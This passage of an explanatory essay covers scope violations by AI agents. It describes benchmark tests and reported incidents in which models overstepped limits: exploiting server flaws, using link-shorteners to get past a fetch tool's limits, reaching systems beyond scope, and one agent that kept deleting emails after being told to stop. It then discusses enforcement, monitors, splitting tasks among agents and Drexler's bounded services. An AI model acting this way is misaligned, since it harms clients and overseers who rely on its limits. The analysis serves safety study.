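| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 67.8% | 42.8% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 55.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 60.6% | 66.9% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% | 95.6% |

There was no simple relationship between a model's capability and how often it stayed within the limits. Opus 4.8 was more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and stayed within the limits twice as often. Trinity's high score may be partly because it rarely got near a limit it could break.

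By the uncorrected count, agents broke a limit in 558 of 1,440 runs (39%). They submitted the answer in only 227 of those, so a test of only the final results would have missed most of the violations. In 46 runs, the agent obtained the answer by forbidden means but didn't submit it, which is better than using it but still violates the client's limits.

We should expect lower rates in ordinary work, where an agent can usually finish without breaking a rule. The tasks also look like security competitions, and a model may behave differently in a game than in work for a real client. Half of the runs with limits used casual wording and half used a formal list of rules. The formal version made no consistent difference, and that result probably applies beyond these tasks. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that companies should state limits clearly but shouldn't treat this as a substitute for technical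 barriers and monitoring.

The newest models seem much better. In a similar test by OpenAI, where models faced difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. In another test, Astra never tried to get around a refusal by Auto-review, even when OpenAI had made the reviewer easy to evade and the task impossible to complete without doing so.

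This is a large improvement, but some risk may remain even with a score of 0%. If a model shows no violations in 100 runs (an invented number, since OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the real one), its true violation rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A company that runs thousands of agents would notice violations even at a far lower rate.

### What happened on real systems

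Anthropic's models went beyond their limits on real websites and networks several times in 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) groups one set of cases into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or of runs reviewed, so no rate can be calculated from these cases.

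In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models.

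In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, so the barrier the testers were relying on didn't exist. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four incidents, and a later scan of about 481 million found no others as severe. Most of those runs had no internet access to misuse, so dividing 4 by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate.

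All of these security tests had narrow goals, such as retrieving one piece of data. The goals specified a result but didn't restrict how the agent could achieve it. A narrow task can even add pressure to break a rule, because an agent that can't complete its only task has nothing else to work on.

### What the system has to enforce

A written instruction is enough when an occasional violation would be tolerable. Suppose an agent obeys a prohibition in 99.9% of the runs in which breaking it would help. Over 1,000 such runs, the agent has a 63% chance of breaking the prohibition at least once. That risk may be acceptable for a rule about a report's format, but not for one about payments.

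At the law firm, the system should therefore enforce at least these limits:

- The agent never receives the bank password. A separate program makes payments, and only after a partner has approved them.
- The ledger accepts drafts from the agent but no final entries.
- The network connection reaches the firm's own files and nothing else.
- The agent can't edit the log of its own actions.
- A partner can stop the run from outside the conversation. Yue's agent kept deleting emails after three messages telling it to stop.

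The firm can only ask the agent to follow other limits, because no program can check them. It has to rely on the model's judgment to look for later addenda and to ask when a clause is unclear.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that the system never issued, however capable the agent becomes. This is true, but a capable agent may gain access another way. In the cases Anthropic reported in October, Claude sometimes got past a barrier by exploiting a flaw or a token. More capable models should be better at finding such flaws, so enforcement has to improve as models do.

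Barriers therefore need their own testing and monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In runs that used Anthropic's own sandbox tools, the company found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources, although models did exploit some configuration errors. Rijo reports that Anthropic has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring is reliable. OpenAI adds that monitoring can't replace alignment, and wants models to stay within their authorized scope so that the protections never have to act.

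Published guidance supports narrow permissions more directly than narrow tasks. Microsoft's July 2026 advice on least privilege for AI agents covers identity, access and the tools an agent can use. Caldwell and colleagues recommend technical barriers based on their own test results, and Anthropic cut internet access in response to incidents. Anthropic also recommends dividing work among sub-agents, but its reason is to keep unneeded files out of the main context, which concerns quality rather than safety.

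### Drexler's bounded services

The broadest case for narrow tasks predates today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could provide every service people want without any single system having broad goals of its own. In this model, which Drexler called comprehensive AI services, many task-focused systems would do the work, including developing new systems.

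Drexler gives several reasons why this arrangement would be safer. Developers can test each component separately, which is easier than testing one embedded in a larger agent that might have an incentive to deceive the testers. They can also have independent systems compete with and criticize one another. Lastly, training a system hard on a bounded task should remove whatever doesn't serve that task, including any planning for world domination.

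The last argument is the most doubtful. It may well apply to long-term plans unrelated to the task, since those would waste effort. But training that rewards a system only for finishing will also reward breaking rules when that helps it finish. To prevent this, developers also have to penalize side effects and rule violations during training. The agents in ScopeBench broke limits because they were pursuing their assigned task, and a sharper focus on that task wouldn't obviously have stopped them.

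Drexler acknowledges that the model leaves some danger. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that some combinations of components could behave in unexpected ways. He also warns that services able to build other AI systems would make dangerous agents easier to build.

The MAKER paper makes a similar argument on a smaller scale. In each call, the model sees only one position of the puzzle and returns one move, which limits both what it knows and what it can affect. Several calls work on each move separately, so they have little chance to coordinate on something harmful. Small models can do most of the work, which avoids the risks of more powerful ones.

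Their experiment didn't test any of this, because a model that moves disks in a puzzle has no chance to do harm. ScopeBench gives only mixed support to the idea that small models are safer. The weakest models broke few limits, but Qwen3.6 35B, a fairly small model, broke them in more than half of its runs. The argument about coordination holds only if the calls are truly separate. Agents that can see one another's work may copy its faults, as the experiments on cheating showed.

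Notes, searchable histories and shared task records also weaken this protection, because they could carry a harmful plan from one agent to the next. An office that wants MAKER's safety benefit would have to restrict what agents can pass on and accept losing some useful knowledge.

### When harmless parts make a harmful whole

An agent that sees only part of a task may not recognize that the whole is harmful. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful outcomes rose from 73.0% to 92.7% of tasks when Claude 4.5 Sonnet worked in a multi-agent system, where splitting the work into subtasks hid the harm.

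Different parts of a system can be narrow in different ways. A reviewer can see the original request, the plan and the combined result but have no permission to act, while each agent that acts sees very little. The reviewer then has enough context to recognize when the steps add up to something harmful, and no acting agent has enough access to do much damage. This uses extra tokens, and the reviewer's long context brings back the problems of length and distraction that narrowing was meant to avoid.

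Agents can also combine their permissions. One agent might be able to read confidential files and another to email people outside the firm. Neither can leak a file alone, but they can if they exchange messages. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining all the agents' permissions together before deployment to find combinations that need an approval step or a redesign. The law firm would then apply least privilege to the group of agents as well as to each one.

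Dividing the task also moves some of the checking to whoever combines the parts. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on testing and assuring AI agents. It points out that failures often arise from interactions among planning, memory, tools, users and other agents, so testing the parts separately can't show that the whole system is safe. Only 14 of the papers dealt mainly with whether a system stays reliable over time, compared with 105 on how agents behave in evaluations.

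The number of pairs of reports that could contradict each other grows from 45 with ten sub-agents to 190 with 20. In the damage calculation, the chance of harm was 0.2% with limited access and review. If harmless-looking parts combined into something harmful in 0.5% of runs, that would become the largest risk, and checking individual actions would not reduce it.

Splitting the task can still reduce the total checking. A person can compare a short list of proposed corrections with the bills much faster than they can read the record of a 400-action run. But someone still has to check the combined result, because it can be wrong even if all ten parts were approved.

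### Whether narrow agents can compete

Even if narrow agents are safer, companies may not use them. Gwern Branwen made this argument in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only gives people information or advice, while an agent AI acts by itself. Branwen argued that agents will be worth more because they don't have to wait for a person at every step, and that they should become more capable because they can choose what to compute and which data to learn from. Companies that insisted on tools would then lose to competitors that used agents.

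Drexler reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that general agents "offer no compelling value". He argued that customers want particular services, that no service needs every ability at once, and that a collection of focused systems could provide all of those services.

So far, each has been partly right. Companies have adopted agents quickly, and these agents run on general models instead of specialized components, which fits Branwen's prediction better. But companies can choose a model's capability and its access separately, and they often give a general model a narrow job with narrow permissions.

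The competitive disadvantage comes from the limits themselves. If a person needs two minutes to review an action, approving all 400 actions in a run takes more than 13 hours, and few companies would pay for that. Approving only the 20 that reach live systems takes 40 minutes. People already intervene in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents, so a few planned interruptions might not slow the work much.

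The agents that ported Bun worked on copies of the code, where a mistake could waste time but not lose a customer's data. This suggests that a company could keep most of the speed of autonomous agents on work that can be done on a copy and inspected before release. The approach suits an agent that negotiates with suppliers or answers customers much less well, because each message takes effect as soon as the other person reads it. A company that wants full speed on that kind of work has to accept more risk.
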